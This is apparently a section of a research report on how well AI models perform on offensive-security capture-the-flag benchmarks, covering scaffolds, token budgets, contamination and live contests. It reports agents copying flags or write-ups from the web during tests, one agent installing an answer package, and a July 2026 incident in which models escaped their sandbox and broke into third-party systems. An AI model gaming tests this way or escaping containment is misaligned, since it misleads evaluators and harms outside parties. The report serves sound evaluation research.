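Evasion may have stayed hard for models because a clumsy attempt can spoil the run when a security tool is monitoring it. In most CTF challenges, a solver can try a hundred wrong ideas without penalty and needs only one to work. Full marks in other areas are therefore little evidence of whether models could stay hidden in a real network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* advises readers more broadly to treat the scores as a measure of assisted reasoning, not of effectiveness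 in real attacks.

### OpenAI's replacement set

After GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's professional-level collection, OpenAI assembled a harder set of 63 publicly available challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved even with a large amount of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them in the first system card that used the set, and OpenAI retired the test as saturated when it assessed GPT-6 Astra.

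OpenAI probably made the set useful for less time by choosing challenges that a single model had failed. A model can fail a challenge because the challenge is hard or because the model has a particular weakness that its successor lacks, and this method selects both kinds. The solutions may also have been public, which private challenges were meant to prevent.

Some security companies had given up on public tests well before this. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-driven security testing, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater has a commercial reason to emphasise the agents' abilities, but the results on Cybench and OpenAI's collections are consistent with his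 account.

### Newer tests with low scores

Two puzzle-style tests from 2026 appear to contradict this picture, because even the best models scored low. The first, DeepRed, comes from *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) and uses ten public practice machines. A model has to break into each machine and then gain full control of it. The researchers divided each solution into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold, and gave partial credit for each. They ran ten models three times on every machine. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the second-best completed 22%.

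Al-Kaswan and colleagues deliberately chose machines of low to moderate difficulty, not expert-level ones, and in preliminary tests no model took full control of any of them. The low scores have more to do with the choice of models and the limits on each run than with the difficulty of the machines. To keep costs down, the researchers excluded any model priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The ten they tested included no Claude model and nothing from OpenAI newer than GPT-5.1 Codex Max, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were available by April 2026, the date of the researchers' cost figures.

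Each run also had a limit of 60 steps, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average, so many of its runs probably reached it. But more steps might not have helped much, because the researchers saw most of the progress in the first 20, after which models tended to repeat failed commands, start again or give up. DeepRed is good evidence that cheaper models struggled to keep track of a long task in early 2026, but it doesn't show that the strongest models did.

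The second and more recent test, BB Arena's leaderboard *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, ranks models on 100 private labs, which are practice targets made up of websites and the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Models get no source code or hints, and they must prove all four stages of a lab to get credit for solving it. As of the 25 November 2026 update, Claude Opus 5 was first with 22 labs, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each.

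Opus 5 often completed some stages of a lab without solving it. It proved 178 of the 400 stages, 88 of them in the 22 labs it solved and 90 in labs it failed. The headline score is much lower than a count of individual stages would be, because a lab counts only if the model proves all four stages.

The ranking also omits the strongest models of the time: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. BB Arena tested 31 configurations, meaning models at particular effort settings, and left 11 unranked because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs. Some of the missing models may be among those 11. The 22 is therefore the best score among ranked models, and the most capable model might score much higher.

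Some of the newer ranked models in BB Arena solved fewer labs than older ones. GPT-6 Sol solved 5, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12, and Grok 4.7 solved fewer than Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Sol may have stopped too early, since it spent about six minutes on each lab, compared with 24 for Opus 5. BB Arena's results therefore reflect how long a model keeps working and its settings, as well as its skill.

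BB Arena's operator also has a financial interest in the result, since it markets such black-box labs to AI developers as training material, and labs that leading models can't solve are easier to sell. The scores may still be accurate, and requiring proof of every stage is a sensible safeguard against false claims of success. But the labs are private and the operator runs the test, so a buyer or a government would want independent results from the missing models before concluding that this kind of puzzle remains difficult for AI.

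## Scaffolds, attempts and token budgets

A CTF score depends on both the model and the test set-up, which includes the scaffold, the number of attempts, the token budget and the condition of the challenges. In Palisade's tests on InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 challenges in a basic scaffold with one attempt at each, and 79 in Palisade's best scaffold with up to five attempts at each.

### How Palisade's agent reached 95%

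Palisade started with InterCode's own scaffold, which gave GPT-4o ten turns. On each turn, the model saw the challenge description and its last five commands, with the output of each cut to 500 characters, and chose the next command. When Palisade allowed ten attempts instead of one, each from a clean start, the number of challenges solved rose from 26 to 43.

Palisade then fixed practical problems it found in the logs. It gave the model its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. It raised the limit to twelve turns, because the agent often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. It moved the agent to Kali Linux, which comes with security tools, and installed software the model had tried to use. It also turned on structured output, which makes a model fill in fixed fields, so the scaffold could reliably tell commands from comments.

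Palisade next had the model look at the files, write a plan and revise it halfway through. This beat the basic scaffold, but ReAct (for "reasoning and acting") did better. With ReAct, the model writes down its reasoning about the latest output, chooses a command, reads the result and repeats. GPT-4o solved 83% of the challenges this way with ten turns.

The final agent used ReAct and had 30 turns. Before the twelfth turn, o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, wrote a plan for GPT-4o to follow. This agent achieved the 95% score, with up to five attempts per challenge. Palisade also tried a more elaborate method, in which the agent tested five possible commands at each step and pursued the two most promising, but it did no better.

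Palisade changed one thing at a time in the final agent to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the results from *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

| Change to the final agent | Solved (of 85) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in place of GPT-4o | 71 | −10 |
| No structured output | 73 | −8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | −4 |
| No plan | 78 | −3 |
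| No extra software | 78 | −3 |
| 10-second limit on each command instead of 5 minutes | 78 | −3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | −2 |

The most valuable of these scaffold features was a fixed format for the model's answers. Differences of two or three challenges could easily be due to chance, so the table is weak evidence that planning helped.

The separate effects of the five scaffold features that Palisade removed add up to 21 challenges. But GPT-4o solved 36 more challenges in the final scaffold, when it wrote its own plan, than in the basic one, despite having half as many attempts. Much of the remaining gain probably came from the ReAct loop, which Palisade considered its most important improvement but did not remove in this experiment. The model's longer memory may also have contributed.

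None of this required much expertise or money. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* found that an attacker could improve an agent's performance on the same suite by more than 40% relative to its baseline, without outside help, using the equivalent of eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip.

### EnIGMA's interactive tools

EnIGMA, the scaffold behind the earlier score of 72%, let the model keep interactive sessions open and continue typing into them. An ordinary scaffold waits for each command to finish, but some hacking tools need input while they run. A debugger, for example, pauses a program and waits for instructions, and a challenge server may send a series of questions over one connection.

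Several later projects adopted the approach. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used a successor, EnIGMA+, with interactive tools for debugging and communicating with remote servers. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) argued that a better working environment matters at least as much as technical knowledge. Its scaffold also had interactive command lines and gave models hints when they used tools they often struggled with.

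Palisade, by contrast, banned interactive tools and text editors for simplicity and still scored higher than EnIGMA, so a model doesn't need interactive tools to do well on InterCode-CTF. These tools, EnIGMA's main feature, may still be useful. A debugger helps most with binary exploitation, and Palisade's list had only one challenge of that kind, so the suite could hardly have shown their benefit.

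According to *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which introduced EnIGMA+, the original EnIGMA stopped each attempt after $3 of model use, while EnIGMA+ stopped it after 40 turns. Under a dollar cap, a model that costs five times as much per token gets a fifth as many tokens. A turn cap removes that disadvantage but favours models that do more in each turn.

### What a larger token budget buys

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to allow long runs. Models tended to lose track of what they had tried or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave models from before and during November 2025 much higher limits than usual, up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. The newer models gained more from the higher limits. Models solved about 8% of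 AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that success rates increased roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain from each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling requires 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while a doubling from 50 million requires another 50 million for the same gain.

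A model can't consider 50 million tokens at once, so AISI's scaffold condensed older material to fit the context window, which is the amount of text a model can consider at one time. Larger windows may have contributed to recent progress. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that players noticed a jump in AI performance in January and February 2026. The jump coincided more closely with the spread of windows approaching a million tokens than with the release of any one model. Some competitors were also spending heavily by then, including a team that reportedly used about $8,000 of model credits at a single event in October 2025.

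Extra tokens help on simulated networks as well as on separate puzzles. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on two cyber ranges also rose with the logarithm of the token budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. An operator can get this improvement without special skill by paying for a longer run.

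The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured horizons using 291 tasks and time estimates from ten professionals. It drew on seven tests, including all three main public CTF suites, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. With 2 million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When Lyptus reran the failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

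Lyptus estimated that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, an increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours equals about ten months of progress in models. But the larger budget doesn't account for the whole increase, because the rerun also gave the model a second attempt at the tasks it had failed. Suppose the model has a 29% chance of solving a task with 2 million tokens. If it gets another try whenever it fails, its overall chance is 1 − 0.71², or about 50%, even with the same budget for each attempt. Lyptus would have had to rerun the failures with the original 2 million tokens as well to separate the two effects.

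Horizon estimates from different studies are even harder to compare. Peters used the same basic method in an earlier study and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025. Lyptus found a horizon of 3.1 hours, 31 times as long, for a model released early in 2026. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, eight months of progress would account for less than a threefold increase, so most of the difference must come from the tests. Peters relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate how long people would take.

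### Two scores on Cybench

Cybench scores differ widely even among strong models from 2026. Anthropic's corrected scores for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are both 100%, but the audit *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* found that six strong models recovered a median of only 36% of the flags, with a $3 limit on each attempt.

One possible explanation is that $3 wasn't enough, since AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average. But *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested five of the same six models on Cybench with even less money, using a simple ReAct agent that could run commands and Python code. Its results were averaged over three runs of each of 39 challenges.

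| Model | Limit per attempt | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | $2.10 | 73.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $2.10 | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% |

The audit's sixth model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Kassianik and colleagues did not test. Whatever its score, the median of the six in their tests would have been between about 73% and 75%, twice the audit's figure. The choice of models and the size of the cap cannot explain this difference, so the remaining explanations are the scaffold and the way the challenges were set up.

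The audit used D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one agent plans and hands work to others, with its default settings. Such a scaffold may use up the $3 cap faster than a single agent would, because each agent has to read its instructions and report back. In one run on a Cybench web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the server it was supposed to attack, which is direct evidence of a fault in the set-up. With the same scaffold and cap, the six models recovered a median of 87% of the flags in a separate set of HackTheBox challenges. HackTheBox is also the source of 17 of Cybench's 40 challenges. The separate set may have been easier, but unreachable servers could account for much of the low Cybench score.

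The rest of the gap, from about 74% to 100%, has other causes. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 of its 117 attempts, and Kassianik and colleagues classified the seven failures as refusals, so it solved every challenge that it didn't refuse. Its attempts cost about 36 cents on average. Only five of Opus 4.8's 28 failures were refusals, so the spending limit probably mattered more. In a June run, its score was 56% if attempts stopped at $0.80 and 74% with the full $2.10, and a higher limit might have raised it further. The challenges that Anthropic left out may also have contributed to the gap.

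Refusals can distort a score far more than they did for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that something else may have changed between the runs. Even so, the lower score badly understates the model's ability.

Price per token matters too. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, scored 86.4% within the same $2.10, ahead of Opus 4.8. It used about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8. A ranking under a dollar cap therefore shows which model does the most for the money, and a different model might do best with an ample budget.

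Whether a suite is saturated therefore depends on the set-up. Cybench was saturated for GPT-5.5 in a simple scaffold that cost less than a dollar per attempt, but in D-CIPHER it still seemed far from saturated. High scores are stronger evidence about ability than low ones. A model that reaches the ceiling without cheating in one reasonable set-up can solve the challenges, while a low score in another may only mean that the model hit its spending limit, refused or couldn't connect to the server.

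### RAND's two studies

Two studies by RAND, an American research organisation, suggest how much the set-up matters when people use AI to hack. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people three chains of linked challenges, each amounting to a complete attack. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

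Overall, AI access produced no statistically significant benefit in completing the chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

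RAND then gave the same challenges to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run code on a computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with frozen processes.

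Newer models are only one possible reason for the turnaround. The novices in the trial used chatbots, so they had to understand the advice, run the commands and report the results themselves. Claude Code ran the commands and read the results directly. RAND changed the model, changed the scaffold and removed the novice at the same time, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. To find out, RAND would have to run the 2025 models in Claude Code, or give a new group of novices the 2026 models as chatbots.

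RAND saw one model save time and money by building on the progress that a different model had left behind on a target system. This slightly weakens the comparison, because that run was easier than starting from scratch. It probably doesn't change the overall result, since some model must have made the initial progress.

### Whether scaffolds matter more than models

Some testers conclude from results like these that the scaffold matters more than the model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, makes a strong version of this argument. The firm had 18 models attack a defended company network and look for vulnerabilities in compiled software, with no scaffold beyond the ability to issue commands. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet with an attack scaffold and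 reported that the combination "rivaled" Mythos.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. That is more than the evidence supports, because Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the scaffold. The firm also doesn't explain how much expert knowledge of attacks its engineers built into the software. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one configuration and carry it out in another, so some of the improvement could have come from fewer refusals. The Next Web also notes that the firm simultaneously released a product for disrupting AI attacks.

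Better-documented evidence shows that a scaffold can make a large difference. Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six models on ten simulated networks. Without help, no model completed an attack on any of them. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turns general instructions from a model into specific commands, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. The researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools with these networks in mind, so the improvement might be smaller on others.

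Newer models then began to succeed without the toolkit that earlier models had needed as a scaffold. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes a later Anthropic report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks with only standard, freely available tools.

Results also differ widely between models when the set-up is held constant. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on AISI's 32-step range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This is nearly a sixfold increase, while using ten times as many tokens improved results by at most 59%. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested models on several kinds of simulated network and found that the choice of model mattered most, with Opus 4.6 far ahead on all of them.

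A larger token budget is also a poor substitute for a better model on the hardest tasks. If the 59% gain applies to Opus 4.6, ten times as many tokens raise its average by about six steps, to between 15 and 16. On that trend, it would need nearly 700 times AISI's 100-million-token limit to average all 32 steps. In AISI tests that used up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts.

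Whether the scaffold or the model matters more depends largely on how bad the original scaffold is. Palisade's biggest gains came from letting GPT-4o think before acting, remember what it had done and submit answers in a readable form. Once a scaffold does these things, there may be less to gain. Results from software engineering fit this explanation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares scores on a test of fixing faults in real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even though one of the scaffolds had about a hundred lines of code.

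In another coding test, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained just 0.3% of the variation in whether a model solved a task, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. That difference would hardly affect the score under a generous budget, but it could affect it a great deal under a cap of $2 or $3.

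Scaffolds may still matter as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on a test of general research and reasoning tasks, and predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from a more structured scaffold. GAIA isn't a hacking test, but the result is a reason for testers to try several scaffolds with each new model before they treat a low score as the limit of its ability.

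## Memorised answers, shortcuts and fresh challenges

Spending limits and broken servers can make a score too low. A score can also be too high if the model copied flags from a website or remembered them from training.

### Getting the flag without the exploit

A model can get a correct flag in four main ways without using the intended exploit. It may have memorised the flag from a published solution, which players call a write-up, that was in its training data. With internet access, it can look up a write-up during the run. The test environment may expose the flag, for example in a file that the testers forgot to remove. Very occasionally, the model guesses the flag correctly.

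The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw agents search the web for flags and walkthroughs during its own Cybench runs. Agents also found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI estimated that models succeeded by looking up answers in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs.

Keeping a suite private solves only part of the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the precautions that fail to stop them. Secrecy keeps the challenges out of training data, but a model may still have been trained on the public vulnerability report that a challenge is based on. A new challenge may also follow such a familiar template that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Recognising a template is less clearly a fault in a hacking test than in most other tests, because human players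 also study write-ups of past challenges to recognise similar ones.

Keeping challenges secret or writing new ones does not help if the model can find the answer during the run. Testers can cut off internet access, but that can fail too. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models whose safety settings had been deliberately relaxed escaped their sandbox during a cyber test and broke into third-party systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

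### The CTF-ABACUS audit

The most detailed evidence on shortcuts comes from *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, the August 2026 audit that found low scores on Cybench. Its method, CTF-ABACUS, reconstructs each run from the log to find out where the flag came from. The audit covered 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a Hack The Box collection and a small suite called CTFTiny.

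CTF-ABACUS first puts all the commands and their outputs in order. A language model judge labels each step with an attack phase, such as gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities or exploitation, and with a specific technique. Software finds where the flag first appears, which may be in output from the target, in an outside source or in the tested model's reasoning. The judge then looks for the first step that exploited the target. A run counts as a genuine solve if the exploit came before the flag, and is labelled "undemonstrated exploit" if the target revealed the flag without an exploit.

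Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every run separately, so that neither could favour its own family of models unnoticed. Security researchers then re-judged 92 runs without seeing the judges' labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" labels. People also reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning. They judged that the models had worked out 115 and recalled 9 from training. Of the other three, one had leaked from the run's context, one was a guess, and one was unclear.

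The models recovered 1,056 flags in total. The table combines the audit's counts and percentages.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after a visible exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Model's reasoning, confirmed by reviewers | 115 | 10.9% |
| Target, with no visible exploit (exposed flag) | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

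The share of flags backed by a visible exploit was lowest in Cybench, at 62%, and InterCode-CTF, at 64%. The highest share in any suite was 87%.

When the researchers counted only flags backed by an exploit, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because the stricter rule removes 286 of the 1,056 flags, a relative loss of 27%. The models' ranking also changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box collection.

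The new rankings aren't evidence that some models take more shortcuts than others. Differences between models explained about 0.2% of the variation in the correction between runs, less than the researchers would expect by chance, while differences between suites explained 3.7%. With only six models and a median recovery rate of 87% on the Hack The Box collection, small differences could easily change the rankings.

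### Whether a missing exploit means a missing skill

The stricter rule counts the 115 flags that models worked out in their reasoning as failures, which seems too harsh. In the example of Grandmother's biscuits, a model might shift the letters back by three without running any code. It would have solved the challenge as intended, but the log would contain no exploit. All six models solved one real challenge, `rev-76`, in this way. Counting the 115 flags as successes raises the supported share from 73% to 84%.

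Results are harder to interpret when the flag is exposed. All six models in the audit recovered the flag for Robust CBC, the Cybench cryptography challenge that no model solved in 2024, even with a hint. None carried out the intended attack, because the environment exposed the flag directly. Their success doesn't show whether they could break the encryption, since a model that can already see the answer doesn't need to attempt a difficult attack. To find out, testers would have to remove the exposed flag and run the challenge again.

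The flag may also have been exposed only in the audit's copy of the challenge, since no model found it in 2024. The audit's Cybench set-up had other faults too, so we can't correct Anthropic's Cybench scores simply by subtracting the 31% of recovered flags that the audit found lacked support. Across all four suites, only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models.

Testers can't easily catch shortcuts by searching logs for suspicious commands. The researchers' keyword detector flagged 28% of the runs with an exploit and 29% of the unsupported ones. For instance, a command that lists the readable text in a program may be a sensible step in the analysis or simply print the flag.

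The audit found little direct memorisation, with 9 recalled flags making up less than 1% of the total. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Models looked up answers about as rarely. When Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server in a Cybench web challenge, it found a write-up containing the flag in the organisers' public code repository. In both cases, a fault in the set-up had blocked the intended solution.

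But 9 is a minimum for the influence of memory, because the method in a write-up is much easier to remember than the exact text of a long, random-looking flag. If a model remembers which flaw to look for and then exploits it, the log will contain a genuine exploit, and CTF-ABACUS will label it as one. Testers can't use logs alone to distinguish this from a solution the model found itself, so they need challenges for which no write-up exists.

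### Reused challenges against live ones

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) directly compared models' performance on old and live challenges. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 old challenges from NYU CTF Bench, and then in five live competitions in 2025. Each model ran in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with up to three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt.

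Giving each agent its own account in a live competition crowds the scoreboard, but if the agents share an account, a challenge that one has solved appears as solved to all the others. CTFusion enters all the agents as a single team but keeps a separate record for each. It sends only the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers and checks the rest itself.

On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. All six pairings of model and scaffold did better on the reused set. Contamination could plausibly explain the gap, because the developers give training-data cut-offs in 2024 and 2025, after many write-ups of the NYU challenges had appeared.

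Differences in difficulty may also explain much of the gap. Lee and colleagues compared the contests' weights on CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, and found them broadly similar. But the researchers call the weights a coarse measure and say they can't separate difficulty from contamination. One of the five live events, SekaiCTF, was a professional-level contest, while the NYU challenges come from a student contest.

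Lee and colleagues also tried to stop two of the models from relying on memory by telling them not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". Successes on the reused challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence of contamination, because a model that takes the instruction literally may also avoid using general security knowledge that it needs. It is also unclear whether a model can ignore what it remembers. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a safeguard, because they work only if the tested model follows them.

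The evidence on web lookups is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues added a search tool to D-CIPHER, its average solve rate across three models on 180 NYU challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 successes to 130. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a write-up. In one run, the agent installed a public software package for the suite, which contained all the answers, and printed the flag it needed.

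The 62 extra successes are fewer than the 71 cheating attempts, so copying could account for the entire gain. The researchers made copying more likely by instructing the agent to begin every challenge with a web search, which they did to imitate human players. In a live competition, though, a search may explain a technique but shouldn't turn up the answer.

### Rewritten challenges

Testers can also alter an old challenge so that it looks new. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) presents Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does. The tool runs a known solution to confirm that the same exploit still works.

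They started with 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. Nine models, some with more than one reasoning setting, attempted every version five times. The table shows the average success rate for each kind of rewriting.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables and functions | 97.3% |
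| Misleading or meaningless comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same combination, with new names | 55.7% |
| Code compressed and disguised by an obfuscation program | 22.9–28.8% |

Models evidently didn't depend on recognising familiar names in the code. They also weren't simply reciting memorised flags, because their success fell sharply as rewriting made the code harder to read. Rewriting leaves the flag unchanged, so a model that had memorised it could have submitted it for any version.

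The figures for obfuscated code overstate how well models can work out what such code does. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the program, which works even if the code is unreadable. If models always solved those three, they succeeded on only about 5% to 12% of attempts at the other 13.

Most of these failures were due to the amount of work required rather than mistakes in reasoning. Honarvar and colleagues found that 97.9% of failed runs hit the 200,000-token limit, and only 1.1% ended because of too many wrong flags. Models made about twice as many tool calls on the combined rewrites as on the originals. The token limit is small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might restore much of the lost success.

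Rewriting a challenge can't rule out that a model is using a remembered method, because each new version has the same vulnerability as the original. Solving the new versions can show that the model understands the code it is given, but not that it would have found the flaw without having seen a write-up of the original.

### Live competitions with people

Challenges in a live competition have no published write-ups yet, and human teams attempt them at the same time as the AI. The table lists the main events with usable figures.

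| Event | Human and AI entrants | Challenges | Best result with AI | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 403 teams registered; 152 human and 6 AI teams solved at least one | 20 | 19 solved, 20th place | None during the event |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 8,129 teams; 4 AI agents | 62 | 20 solved, 859th place | Operators stopped the best agent after three hours |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 958 human and 120 AI teams made an attempt | 36 | 32 solved; best human team solved 36 | People supervised the agents |
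| University contest, published February 2026 | 95 people; 12 agent configurations | 17 | 12 solved, second place | None; first place with some help |
| Insomni'hack, 2025–26 season | Not given | 30 | 27 solved, first place | A human team used AI |

Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe the first two events, at which Palisade hosted AI entrants, in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. For AI vs. Humans, they chose cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could solve without contacting another machine. They aimed for a difficulty at which Palisade's own agent would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best agent, CAI, finished 20th, which put it in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

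Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts five AI teams, not four, that solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and reports that 19 human teams solved all 20. Anthropic entered Claude, which solved 19 and came 30th. The researcher running it started it 32 minutes late, then left it running and went back to moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd with an on-time start. The one challenge that no AI team solved was also the hardest for people, and about 14% of human teams solved it.

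The ranks at Cyber Apocalypse are a weaker measure of ability. CAI finished 859th, but its developers stopped it after three hours, when it was 22nd, according to their paper, *CAI* (2025). That early rank probably overstated its ability, because many human teams had barely started. Palisade's own agents solved at most 5 of the 62 challenges. Petrov and Volkov blame their scaffold, which wasn't designed to interact with outside machines, as about two-thirds of the challenges required.

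AI entrants often started quickly and then fell back. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour of an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb in June 2025 and reached fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and came 39th of about 180 teams. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI was leading a 48-hour contest on industrial systems after seven hours but finished sixth. An agent can work on many easy challenges at once, so its early lead is weak evidence of how it will do on the hard ones.

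In April 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in the hardest contests of that spring, PlaidCTF and the qualifying round for DEF CON's competition, but it still could not solve any challenges in either. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved none.

### People still ahead in November 2025

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, gives the results of NeuroGrid, a much larger comparison that ran for 72 hours. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate. The average of these ratios was 3.2 across all active teams, but only 1.69 among the top 5% of each group. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Three challenges were not solved by any AI team.

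The human field was eight times as large, which gave it more chances to include an exceptional team. The comparison also doesn't measure AI alone, because people supervised the agents. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes one entrant's supervision, which involved launching an agent called BoxPwnr, watching for it to stop, and encouraging it to try something new when it gave up. BoxPwnr captured 38 of 45 flags (some challenges had more than one) and came fifth without its operator solving any challenge by hand.

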